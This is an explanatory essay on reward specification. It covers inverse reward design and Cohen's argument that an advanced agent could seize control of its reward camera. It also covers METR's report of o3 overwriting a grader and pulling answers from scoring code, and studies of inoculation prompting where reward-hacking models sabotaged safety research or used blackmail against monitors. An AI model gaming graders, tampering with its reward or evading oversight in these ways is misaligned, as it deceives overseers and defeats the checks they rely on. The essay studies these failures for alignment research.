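Alex Turner concludes that a policy trained on reward need not aim at reward. By his test, an agent aims at reward if it would reliably choose reward without the task over the task without reward. Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the tidying, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no obvious reason to press it, because training has strengthened its tendencies about rubbish and not any tendency to seek button presses. Turner compares this to eating pizza with friends.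 The taste triggers reward in the brain, which reinforces the thoughts that led to eating it, and those are mostly about friends and pizza.

One objection is that training selects policies for high reward, so the resulting policies should pursue reward. Alex Turner answers that selection for reward is also selection for everything that accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training favours reaching red objects just as strongly as pursuing reward. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced animals that want food and company. Another objection is that some learning algorithms provably find the policy with the highest return. The proofs assume that the learner explores far more than it safely could in the real world, where an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

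The second reply is weaker in a game, where an agent can lose thousands of battles without harm. The StarCraft agents may well have come close to the highest reward available, but their behaviour in training doesn't show whether they aimed at reward. An agent that had only learned the habit of attacking, waiting and attacking again would behave the same way.

Alex Turner limits his argument to one family of algorithms, and says he hasn't worked out how it applies to language models, which have already learned a great deal about rewards before reinforcement learning starts. A policy trained by a simple algorithm might also learn to plan and use that ability to pursue reward. His argument therefore leaves open that some policies aim at reward, but it shows that specification gaming is no evidence that they do. The camping agents in NetHack, for example, needed only a tendency to stay and fight,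 which training had reinforced.

### What could a learner infer from its rewards?

A more advanced learner might form beliefs about where its rewards come from and choose the action it expects to bring the most reward. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that such a learner faces an ambiguity its past rewards can't resolve.

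Their example, which Cohen explains in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, assumes that the designers have already solved the problem of measuring what they want. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits in the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward. From its past rewards, the agent could form either of two hypotheses:

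- *Distal* (the far one): the reward is the number on the box.
- *Proximal* (the near one): the reward is the number the camera sees.

As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, both hypotheses fit every reward the agent has ever received. They come apart if someone holds a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera:

| Situation | Distal prediction | Proximal prediction | Reward received |
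|---|---|---|---|
| Box shows 0.6, clear view | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Box shows 0.6, paper shows 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

An agent that tried this would drop the distal hypothesis, because the reward comes through the camera. Its best plan would then be to control what the camera sees and stop anyone from interfering. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* adds that such an agent could always use more energy to reduce the remaining risk to the camera.

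Cohen says the argument assumes that the agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about its reward and plans rationally when it is uncertain. The agent must also find the two hypotheses comparably plausible, have an easy way to test them and be able to overcome human resistance. Cohen has designed an agent that violates the planning assumption. He also thinks the argument fails for a chess program, because "I get reward for winning" is a much simpler hypothesis than one about a computer on planet Earth that simulates a chessboard. The argument is a prediction about very capable agents that choose their actions to maximise reward. Alex Turner thinks training doesn't automatically produce agents that do this.

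One of the podcast's hosts suggested ruling out the proximal hypothesis during training by covering the box with paper a few times and telling the agent that those rewards didn't count. Cohen replied that the designers would need some signal for "didn't count", such as a button. The agent could then adopt the hypothesis that the reward is what the camera sees *as long as nobody is pressing the button*, which fits both the old and new evidence. He allowed that enough such complications might make the proximal hypothesis too elaborate for the agent to give much weight to, and he would like people to investigate the idea.

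The problem resembles Kripke's about addition and quus, since the same past outputs fit more than one function. But in Kripke's argument about machines, the rival functions differ only for inputs that the machine will never receive, whereas Cohen's agent can use a sheet of paper to produce an input for which the possible reward functions differ.

The reward code in this example gives exactly one number for each camera image, as it should on the no-gap view. But the agent has only a list of those numbers, not the code, so it has to work out what they track in the world. A reward function can therefore allow only one reading and still leave a gap for the learner.

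Closing this gap wouldn't help the designers, however. If they showed the agent the source code, it would learn that its reward comes from the camera image, without even needing the paper. Understanding the computation correctly would lead the agent away from the designers' purpose, because they want it to act on the distal hypothesis, which is false as a theory of the reward signal.

Whether this is *interpretation* depends on how broadly one uses the word. Neither hypothesis is about what anybody meant. The agent is like the person in Raymond Turner's story who found a program on a scrap of paper and guessed what it computed, except that the agent can't read the program. If a prediction fails, the agent revises its hypothesis. Someone interpreting a request also has to ask what the other person wanted, and the answer may not be whatever best predicts the next reward.

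### People who exploit loopholes

People sometimes take an instruction in a sense they know the speaker didn't intend. A child told to put the tablet down, for example, can lay it on the table and keep playing. Sophie Bridgers, Tomer Ullman and colleagues have studied this behaviour in adults and children, and found in *Loopholes: A window into value alignment and the communication of meaning* (2025) that people reliably distinguish it from both compliance and plain refusal. Participants expected someone to look for a loophole mainly when that person didn't share the speaker's goal and would face consequences for refusing openly.

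The team's study *Learning loopholes* (2025) found that children begin to exploit loopholes at around five or six. Children thought a loophole would get them into less trouble than disobeying, and they became better at inventing loopholes as they got older.

To exploit a loophole on purpose, the child has to understand what the parent wants, notice that "put down" has another sense, and see that this sense gives her an excuse. The excuse works only if the parent's words allow that sense. A waiter who brought a mile-wide hamburger couldn't plausibly claim to have misunderstood the order.

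Krakovna and colleagues liken specification gaming to a student who copies homework to get the right answers. Both the student and the agent get credit without doing what the credit was for. But the student knows that homework is for learning, whereas the StarCraft agents had no information about the purpose of the damage points. The agents also had no second meaning to choose, because the formula was unambiguous, and they had nobody to make excuses to. The child with the tablet is a better comparison for a language model that can say what its user wanted and cheats anyway.

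## Can the designer's purpose be inferred from the reward function?

The StarCraft agents received only numbers, with no information about who had chosen them or why. A robot that had the reward function, and knew that a person had written it for a particular training environment, could infer more about that person's purpose. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that such a robot should treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, not as a definition of it.

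In their example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot to drive to a target. She expects dirt paths and lawns, so she writes a reward for reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass where possible. But the robot comes to lava, which Alice never considered, so her terrain-recognition software gives it a meaningless label and the reward for driving onto it is arbitrary. A robot that maximises this reward may drive straight into it.

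### Reasoning backwards from the reward

The alternative is for the robot to work out what Alice might have wanted, given that she wrote this reward for that training environment. The calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence:

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w̃ | w, M) × P(w)

Here w is a candidate for the true reward, w̃ is the proxy that Alice wrote, and M is the training environment. The probability that w is the true reward, given the proxy and the environment, is proportional to (∝) its prior probability times the probability that a designer with that true reward would write that proxy for that environment.

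The researchers assume that designers are competent but fallible:

P(w̃ | w, M) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the expected return in M, measured by the true reward w, of a robot trained on w̃. The function exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. A designer is therefore more likely to write a proxy the better she would like the resulting behaviour. The constant β represents her skill. At β = 0 she picks a proxy at random, and when β is large she almost always picks one of the best.

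### The lava example in numbers

Suppose the training map has two routes to the target, one over four squares of dirt and the other over two squares of grass. Each dirt square has a reward of −1, so the dirt route totals −4. Alice can write either −3 or −1 for grass. If she writes −3, the grass route totals −6 and the robot takes the dirt route. If she writes −1, the grass route totals −2 and the robot takes that.

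Alice writes −3. The robot considers four candidates for what she really wants, all equally likely beforehand. Each candidate pairs a value for grass, either −3 or −1, with a value for a kind of terrain missing from the training map, either −11 (it might be lava) or +9 (it might be gold).

If grass is really worth −3, the dirt route is worth −4 to Alice and the grass route −6. With β = 1, the probability that she writes −3 is e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶), or about 0.88. If grass is really worth −1, the grass route is worth −2, and the probability that she writes −3 is e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻²), or about 0.12.

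| Grass | Unfamiliar terrain | Prior | Chance that Alice writes −3 | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −11 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| −3 | +9 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| −1 | −11 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| −1 | +9 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The robot is now 88 percent sure that Alice minds the grass. But the chance that the unfamiliar terrain is dangerous is still 50 percent, because that terrain did not affect the results of any reward on the training map.

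On a new map, the robot can cross two squares of dirt and one square of unfamiliar terrain, or take a detour over six squares of dirt. Suppose the recognition software labels the unfamiliar terrain as dirt.

| How the robot plans | Short route | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the reward as written | −3 | −6 | Short route |
| By the average of the candidates | −3 | −6 | Short route |
| By the worst candidate | −13 | −6 | Detour |

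The average of −11 and +9 is −1, the same as dirt, so a robot that plans by averages ignores its uncertainty. *Inverse Reward Design* therefore plans for the worst case. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which infers rewards from demonstrations, includes a similar test with one tile of unknown value. A planner that used the average rated crossing the tile at 8.0 and going round it at 5.2, so it crossed. When the planner subtracted two standard deviations for uncertainty, the rating for crossing fell to 2.7 and it went round.

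Caution has a price, which the 2017 researchers acknowledge. If the unfamiliar terrain is a pot of gold, the robot will avoid that too.

### The Lavaland experiment

The researchers tested the method on simulated grid maps called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps were 5 percent lava. They counted the runs in which a robot entered a lava square, both for robots that used the inference and for robots that maximised the proxy as written.

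In the easiest version, the robot could recognise lava, but the proxy reward gave it an arbitrary value. Another version imitated reward hacking. The robot had two sensors that always agreed during training, but on the test map one registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. Following the proxy reward could lead the robot onto the lava. A robot that used the inference had no reason to trust one sensor over the other, so it went to a target on which both agreed.

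The harder versions gave the robot 50 raw measurements per square and nothing that identified lava. The proxy reward was +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and the researchers used samples of those three terrains to connect the values to the measurements. In one version they fitted a reward directly to the measurements, and in another they trained software to label each square first.

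The robots that used the inference entered lava much less often overall. They avoided it reliably in the simple versions and did well with raw measurements, but labelling the squares first made the task harder for every method. Once the software has labelled a lava square as a target, the planner no longer has the measurements that could have shown the square was unusual.

The researchers chose the proxies themselves, some at random, instead of having designers write them. The experiment therefore tested whether the inference leads to cautious behaviour, but not whether people write rewards the way the formula assumes.

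### Listeners who ask why a speaker chose these words

*Inverse Reward Design* compares the robot to a listener. People who hear "some of the apples are red" usually conclude that not all of them are, although the sentence would be true if they all were. The usual explanation, which goes back to Grice, is that a speaker who knew they were all red would have said so.

To put numbers on this reasoning, suppose it is equally likely that all the apples are red or that only some are. A listener who considers only the literal meaning is certain that all are red on hearing "all", but gives each possibility 50 percent on hearing "some". Suppose also that the speaker chooses each word with probability proportional to how strongly this listener would then believe the truth. If all the apples are red, "all" would make the listener 100 percent sure of it and "some" 50 percent sure, so the speaker says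 "some" a third of the time. If only some are red, she always says "some". A listener who knows this and hears "some" can be 75 percent sure that not all are red, since 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 0.75.

*Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) gives the general formula, in which L stands for the listener, S for the speaker, u for the words and p for what the speaker was referring to:

L(p | u) ∝ S(u | p) × P(p)

It has the same form as the formula for Alice, with the words replacing the proxy and the speaker's meaning replacing the true reward. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) shows that the two are equivalent under certain conditions. In that paper, speakers choose words to influence what the listener does next, as Alice chooses a reward to influence what the robot does.

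In their simulations, a speaker helps a listener pick tasty mushrooms. She can give an instruction ("pick that one") or describe a feature ("blue ones are worth −2"). Speakers who cared mainly about the patch in front of them often gave instructions or exaggerated descriptions, while those who also cared about later patches preferred true descriptions. When a listener overestimated how far ahead the speaker was thinking, he drew conclusions that were too general and did worse than a listener who took her literally. A robot could make the same mistake if it treated a reward Alice had adjusted for one map as her considered view about all maps.

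People seem to guard against this kind of mistake. Listeners who hear "the tall cup" tend to look for a cup that has a shorter one beside it. But *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) reports that this tendency was no longer detectable when a speaker kept adding needless adjectives, leaving out useful ones and naming objects wrongly. Setting β to 0 in the formula for Alice has a similar effect, because a reward chosen at random is no evidence of its designer's purpose.

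The parallel is mathematical, and it doesn't make Alice's purpose part of what her reward function means. A speaker who says "some" may well intend the listener to conclude "not all", but Alice wasn't hinting at anything about lava, because she had forgotten it existed. If the robot concludes that she might want it to stay off lava, it has learned about her wishes, not about a message she was sending.

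### Is the person teaching?

Robots can also infer a goal from watching someone act, and then it matters whether the person is trying to teach them. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) call a person *literal* if she simply pursues her goal and *pedagogic* if she acts to reveal it. Their literal robot assumes the person is literal, and their pedagogic robot assumes she is pedagogic. Both robots infer the goal from her actions, unlike a robot that follows a reward as written.

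Suppose a robot must infer whether it may walk on the grass, and it sees a person walk on the pavement. If grass is allowed, a literal person uses either surface half the time, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both use the pavement. With equal priors, a robot that assumes the person is literal assigns a 67 percent probability to grass being forbidden, while a robot that assumes the person is pedagogic assigns 100 percent. If the person was literal and grass is allowed, the second robot is wrongly certain that grass is forbidden.

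Milli and Dragan prove that this mistake is never the less costly one. Let U(H, R) be the result that a person H and a robot R achieve together, with subscript 0 for literal and 1 for pedagogic. Then:

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The outer steps hold because each robot does as well as possible with the kind of person it assumes it is working with. The middle step holds because a person who teaches a literal robot does at least as well as one who doesn't try to teach it. So a literal robot with a teacher does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with someone who isn't teaching.

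They also used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through a grid with three colours of tile, each either safe or dangerous. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that a learner would watch them, and also earned a bonus for the learner's points. The literal robot inferred the dangerous colours at least as accurately as the pedagogic one, even from people who were trying to teach, although the difference in that group wasn't statistically significant. One reason may be that the pedagogic model fitted only 70 percent of the people trying to teach better than the literal model did. But this explains only part of the gap, and a model that predicted people's moves better didn't improve the robot's inferences.

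The main danger for a reward designer is leaving something out. A careful teacher who knew about lava would have mentioned it, so a robot that treated Alice as a careful teacher might infer that anything she left out was harmless.

### Which environment did the designer have in mind?

The inference also depends on M. Suppose someone applied the formula to CoastRunners with the real game as M. In that game, the score leads to a boat that circles the lagoon. The formula assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce behaviour they like, so the score would count as evidence that OpenAI's team wanted the boat to circle.

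To avoid this, M has to be the game as the team imagined it, where boats with high scores race well. In that game, the score and a reward for progress both produce good racing, so both would remain plausible candidates for the intended reward. *Inverse Reward Design* allows this because it defines M as the environment where the designer believes the robot will operate. But the code doesn't contain that belief, so somebody has to supply it.

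Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, argue that when a supervisor holds certain mistaken beliefs, there is no true reward to infer. In their example, an agent can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, and the agent can do nothing afterwards. The supervisor has confused the switches. Any reward she would accept as correct makes the agent press the switch she believes is safe, which is the unsafe one.

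The example works because the reward depends on which switch the agent presses. A reward for arriving in the safe state would have satisfied the supervisor and worked in reality. Mechergui and Sreedharan's solution is similar. They represent the purpose as expectations about which states the agent should reach or avoid. These expectations can stay the same when beliefs about the switches change.

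### Separating what people want from their mistakes

Even with the right environment, the formula needs an assumption about how Alice's wishes led to her choice. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot supply it. They describe a person as a pair: a reward function, and a *planner* that turns it into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases. Many pairs produce exactly the same behaviour. Three explanations of why Alice wrote −3 for grass are:

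- She dislikes grass and is good at choosing rewards.
- She likes grass and is consistently bad at choosing rewards.
- She wants nothing in particular and always writes −3.

In the exponential model, every probability stays the same if both β and every value V in the true reward change sign, because (−β) × (−V) = β × V. So no number of examples of Alice's work could distinguish a good designer with one set of wishes from a perverse designer with the opposite set. Asking her wouldn't help either, because her answers are also behaviour.

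Choosing the simplest explanation would probably not pick out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the pair. Reversing both signs adds very little to a program, so the perverse explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. The explanation in which Alice wants nothing is probably simpler than either, because it leaves out her wishes and biases. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that simplicity depends on the programming language, and their argument that sensible explanations are complex is informal.

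The problem resembles the circle in Kripke's argument about machines. We can't tell which of a person's actions are mistakes until we know what she wants, and we can't tell what she wants until we know which actions are mistakes. People still manage to judge each other's motives, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational.

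One such assumption is that β is positive, and few people would object to it. The mistakes designers make are harder to describe. A single β represents Alice's errors as random slips, but she left out lava because she hadn't thought of it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses a more detailed model, in which a person can be careful about some features of a task and careless about others. The robot then asks for new demonstrations that concentrate on the neglected features, and gives those more weight.

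### How much would a safe reward have to convey?

A robot can infer the designer's purpose only from the designer's message and what it already assumed. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study how long that message would have to be to keep a very capable agent safe.

They treat the true reward r* and the proxy r̂ as random variables, since the agent doesn't know beforehand what the designer wants. Each assigns a number to every *outcome*, a whole course of events, however it came about. The agent knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The mutual information I(r*; r̂) measures, in bits, how much the proxy reveals about the true reward, and the designer's message has to contain at least that many bits. The model covers rewards that people write as code and rewards that a program infers from a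 message, including those inferred by a robot.

The main theorem gives a minimum for the expected true reward to reach a safety threshold V†:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ q)

The number q is roughly how well things go, by the true reward, when the agent maximises an arbitrary reward function. D measures the information needed to raise that level to V†. The number p is the best chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent has of bringing about any particular outcome. A single safe outcome may prove impossible, so the designer needs to list about 1/p alternatives.

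Suppose V† is 0.5, q is one in a million and p is one in a billion. Then D is about 9 bits, and the proxy has to convey about 9 billion bits, or a little over a gigabyte. People could supply that much, so the theorem doesn't by itself make safe rewards impractical. Marklund and colleagues expect realistic figures to be far larger. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that one outcome might take terabytes to describe and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

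The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Inverse reward design assumes the opposite, that grass is as bad on a new map as on the old one. A second theorem lets the agent generalise within groups of outcomes that have equal value. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may not help much, because when one outcome is out of reach, similar ones probably are too. It is therefore crucial how far human preferences generalise, which their mathematics does not settle.

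They also prove that, under a mild condition, even a very short message can make an agent more useful than one that knows nothing, as long as something limits how hard the agent optimises. All three results concern a reward that the designer fixes in advance, and the researchers suggest that agents could do better by updating the reward as they go.

### Methods that correct or distrust the written reward

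The 2017 researchers also expected that the robot would need to ask the designer questions. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) does this during development by looking for environments where the current reward might fail and showing them to the designer. Alice would see a map with lava on it before the robot drove. The 2021 paper tests the method on a simplified driving task.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* also treats a written reward as a first attempt. In one example, a traffic controller is rewarded for average speed, which cars can increase by blocking the ramps onto a motorway. People compare the behaviour of a policy trained on the written reward with that of a reference policy, and the method then corrects the reward only where it was wrongly high.

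Other recent methods keep the worst-case planning but don't model why the designer wrote a particular reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) lists inverse reward design among earlier approaches, and trains a policy against a set of rewards that correlate well enough with the true one. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also prepares for the worst reward in a set, but treats rewards that differ only by a potential term as the same, since they have the same best policies. These methods still require someone to decide how wrong the written reward might be.

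Researchers also apply this kind of inference to trained models. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model's behaviour to infer what the model is in effect optimising. It estimates a range of possible objectives because several may fit the same behaviour, so a single answer would be overconfident.

### The inference is also a program

Inverse reward design needs both the reward function's computation and the designer's purpose. The robot must work out what the reward computes and which route that produces on the training map before it can learn anything about Alice's purpose from the −3. But the same −3 supports different conclusions about her purpose if the prior, β or the map is different, so the written reward is evidence about her purpose but isn't identical to it.

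A defender of the no-gap view could add that the inference is itself code, and that its operational semantics fix the result once the prior, β, the training map and the list of candidates are given. In the version that worked best in Lavaland, the planner takes the worst value separately at each step. With the numbers above, this amounts to maximising a new reward function that gives −1 for dirt, −3 for grass and −11 for unfamiliar terrain.

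The program can still be wrong in the same two ways as a reward. If a programmer typed −β instead of β, the program would run a computation the programmer didn't intend, and the robot would become 88 percent sure that Alice *doesn't* mind the grass. The program could also run as intended but defeat its purpose because none of the candidates on its list resembles what Alice wants. The 2017 researchers give the example of terrain described by the red, green and blue values of its colour. Their method considers only rewards that are weighted sums of the measurements, and probably no weighted sum of three colour values would capture how Alice feels about dirt, grass and lava.

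## What changes when the trained model or its grader understands language?

Alice's robot had to work out her wishes from a few numbers and a map. A large language model has learned from a great deal of human writing and can often tell what someone wants from an ordinary request. If specification gaming came from misunderstanding the designer, language models should do less of it than the CoastRunners boat.

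METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, found that models that understand language still exploit flaws in the code that scores them. Its report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring code calculated the correct answer in advance, then timed the program and compared its output with that answer. o3's program searched the running code for the answer and returned it without doing the calculation. It also switched off a step that the timer relied on, so it seemed to finish almost instantly. In another task, o3 replaced the function that graded its work with one that always reported success.

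METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of its runs on one set of tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on a second set, perhaps because o3 could see the whole scoring function there. Unlike the CoastRunners agent, o3 apparently read and understood the scoring code, since cheats like these depend on knowing exactly what the code does.

### Did o3 misunderstand the task?

METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the graphics program matched the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" all ten times. On some other tasks, it consistently answered that its cheating was what the user wanted. METR acknowledges that a model might treat some tests as games where finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge.

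METR also tried stating the intention outright in another task. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces some of the results. With the original prompt, o3 cheated in 16 of 20 runs. It cheated in 19 of 20 when METR added "Please solve this task only using methods the task's designer likely intended." The difference is too small to show that the request made things worse, but the request clearly didn't solve the problem. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs.

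The written instruction and the scoring code called for different behaviour, and o3's behaviour fitted the code. Clark and Amodei had hoped for goals that AI agents couldn't misinterpret, but misinterpretation doesn't seem to have been the problem here. It wasn't quite a loophole either. The child can obey "Put the tablet down" in one sense of the words, but taking the answer from the scorer isn't, in any sense, a method the designer intended.

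A model that can say what the user wanted may not have considered it when choosing what to do, so o3's "no" doesn't prove deliberate defiance. METR points out that o3 received no reward during these tests, and thinks the model carried over a habit of cheating from earlier training, where cheating raised its reward. This fits Alex Turner's account, in which reward shapes a policy's habits without necessarily becoming its aim. People who attempted METR's tasks could also earn more money by scoring higher, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a comparable way.

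### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Developers usually fix a reward that encourages cheating by rewriting it. In 2025, two groups of researchers instead kept the training signal the same and changed the prompt, a method both call *inoculation prompting*. The prompt asks for the unwanted behaviour during training, and the developers remove that request afterwards.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to imitate example answers to maths questions, so the training had no reward function. The answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters, and a model trained on them normally picks up both habits. When the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" before every example, the model later answered other questions in English, often in capitals. When they used the same answers with a prompt about capital letters instead, the model learned to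 answer in Spanish without capitals.

They also used examples of code with hidden security flaws. Earlier research had found that models fine-tuned on such code also give hostile or deceptive answers in unrelated conversations, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Adding the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced this effect. A placebo prompt, worded much like another successful prompt but with no mention of flaws, did not.

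Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, applied the method to cheating. They trained a model on programs that pass the one visible test by hard-coding its answer. If the test checks that a function turns 3 into 6, for example, such a program might return 6 for every input. When the training prompts explicitly asked for code that would pass only the visible test, the model cheated less on ordinary prompts and wrote more correct programs. They describe this as modifying "our instructions to align with our oversight". The equivalent in CoastRunners would be to keep the score as the reward and tell the agent to collect points, but that agent couldn't understand instructions.

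### The same reward with a different stated purpose

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested the idea with reinforcement learning in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They trained a model on programming tasks with tests that it could exploit. The model learned to cheat, and then also misbehaved in situations unrelated to cheating, for example by cooperating with malicious users and sabotaging AI safety research. In other runs, they added a line to the prompt saying that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99 percent of the time, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent.

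*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) lists several lines of this kind, none of which changes the scoring code. One asks the model to cheat whenever it can, because this will help the developers understand their training environments. Another says the only goal is to make the grading script pass. At the other extreme, a line warns that only dangerously misaligned AIs would cheat so badly.

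*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) repeated the comparison with a publicly available model. Jose and Stastny made the tests for 103 programming problems incorrect, so that a program couldn't pass by solving the problem but could pass by cheating, such as by exiting before the tests ran. They then tested for misaligned behavior, such as framing a colleague for misconduct or using blackmail to stop a monitoring system. Models that learned to cheat without being told it was acceptable became more misaligned. Those that were told it was acceptable, and cheated, scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

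Jose and Stastny also tried giving the reassurance before the reward training, by fine-tuning the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as useful to developers. One of these retells the CoastRunners story as the beginning of a success. The model's answers came to favor cheating, even when someone argued against it. But after reward training, its misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55, higher than the 0.25 to 0.36 of models that had learned to cheat without the documents or any reassurance. A model's statements about its developers' wishes may therefore be a poor guide to what it will learn from their rewards.

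*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) summarises a related method from Azarbal and colleagues called *recontextualization*. The model first writes answers under prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then trains on the same answers under prompts that permit it. If an answer contains a cheat, the model learns it as something it had permission to do.

The results vary between models. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated Anthropic's experiment with several open models. The models consistently learned to cheat but became misaligned in other ways only in some runs. Average misalignment was highest with the prompt that asked them to cheat, contrary to Anthropic's result, although according to a discussion of Golechha and colleagues' post, the data were too noisy to show much. Africa and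 Holmes also cite a study in which inoculation only partly protected against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

### How one sentence changes what a reward teaches

The REINFORCE update is the product of a constant α, the return G and ∇ log π(a|s). For a language model, the state s includes the prompt, so ∇ log π(a|s), and therefore the update, can differ between two prompts even if the model cheats in the same way and earns the same return under both.

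Suppose the model can only cheat or solve the problem, and a number z measures its preference for cheating, so that π(cheat) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). The derivative of log π(cheat) with respect to z is then 1 − π(cheat). If α × G = 1, a single rewarded cheat has these effects:

| Prompt | Chance of cheating beforehand | Increase in z |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of cheating | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Cheating is acceptable | 0.90 | 0.10 |

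The update is much smaller in the second row because the prompt already accounts for most of the behaviour. Tan and colleagues similarly suggest that the prompt makes the behaviour less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change as a whole. Wichers and colleagues found that the prompts that most strongly elicited a behaviour before training were usually the best at preventing the model from learning it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases.

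Researchers disagree about exactly why inoculation prompting works. In a discussion of the post *Inoculation prompting*, someone who worked on the project says the original theory was that the prompt made the instructions agree with the behaviour that training reinforces. This person now thinks the prompt works by making the model behave worse than the training data, so that training no longer strengthens a cheating persona.

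On either explanation, someone who had only the reward code could not predict what a model would learn from it. The code gives a particular cheat the same score every time, but what the model learns also depends on what it has read about the reason for the task.

The added lines mostly misstate the designer's purpose, so they give less support than they seem to for the view that a reward function means that purpose. Tan and colleagues didn't want a malicious assistant, and Wichers and colleagues didn't want code that fails on every input but one. The researchers kept the same purpose across the versions of each experiment and changed only what they told the model about it. So if a reward function means its designer's actual purpose, its meaning stayed the same while its effects changed.

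### Is the prompt just another input?

The no-gap view is also consistent with these results. A prompt is an input to the model, like the position of the targets in CoastRunners. Moving the targets might have produced a boat that raced, and nobody would say this changed the meaning of the subtraction. On this view, the experiments only confirm that a reward's effect depends on the learner and its environment.

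Some evidence suggests that the models respond to the prompt as a cue more than as a statement of anyone's wishes. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as his favourite composer. Without inoculation, the models later gave Hitler as their name in 31 percent of replies when a question used the same format as the training data. Training with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost eliminated the effect in most runs when the models were tested without a system prompt. But the persona often returned when the system prompt was "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which uses many of the same words but has the opposite meaning.

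Dubiński and colleagues found something similar with the insecure code. In one dataset, users request the flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching, and models trained on it seem well behaved afterwards. But when the researchers gave unrelated questions a similar educational framing, GPT-4.1 models trained on this dataset gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time. A person who understood that the code was for a class would have no reason to become hostile when someone mentioned a class.

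Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, describe a simpler effect, in which any fixed training prompt, even an arbitrary one, can tie a habit to that prompt, so the habit weakens when the prompt is gone. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a clear example. It added a sentence to the training prompt saying that the test would pass if the model did the task without errors. The models cheated almost every time with the sentence and hardly ever without it.

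Other results are hard to explain unless the content of the prompt matters. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse than requests to cheat. Tan and colleagues first taught a model to answer in capitals when the prompt was "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob". Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculations only after this training, even though their wording was the same. So the effect depended on what the model had learned to associate with the words.

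*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) may help reconcile these findings. Prompts that bring back a suppressed behaviour tend to put the model in an internal state close to its state during training. This similarity predicts the behaviour's return better than similarity of wording or a standard measure of similarity in meaning. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" may produce an internal state close to the one its opposite produces. Africa and Holmes extended the idea by inventing a token that no user can type and training the model to associate it with bad advice. The token then worked as the inoculation prompt, and they conclude that the method hides the behaviour instead of deleting it.

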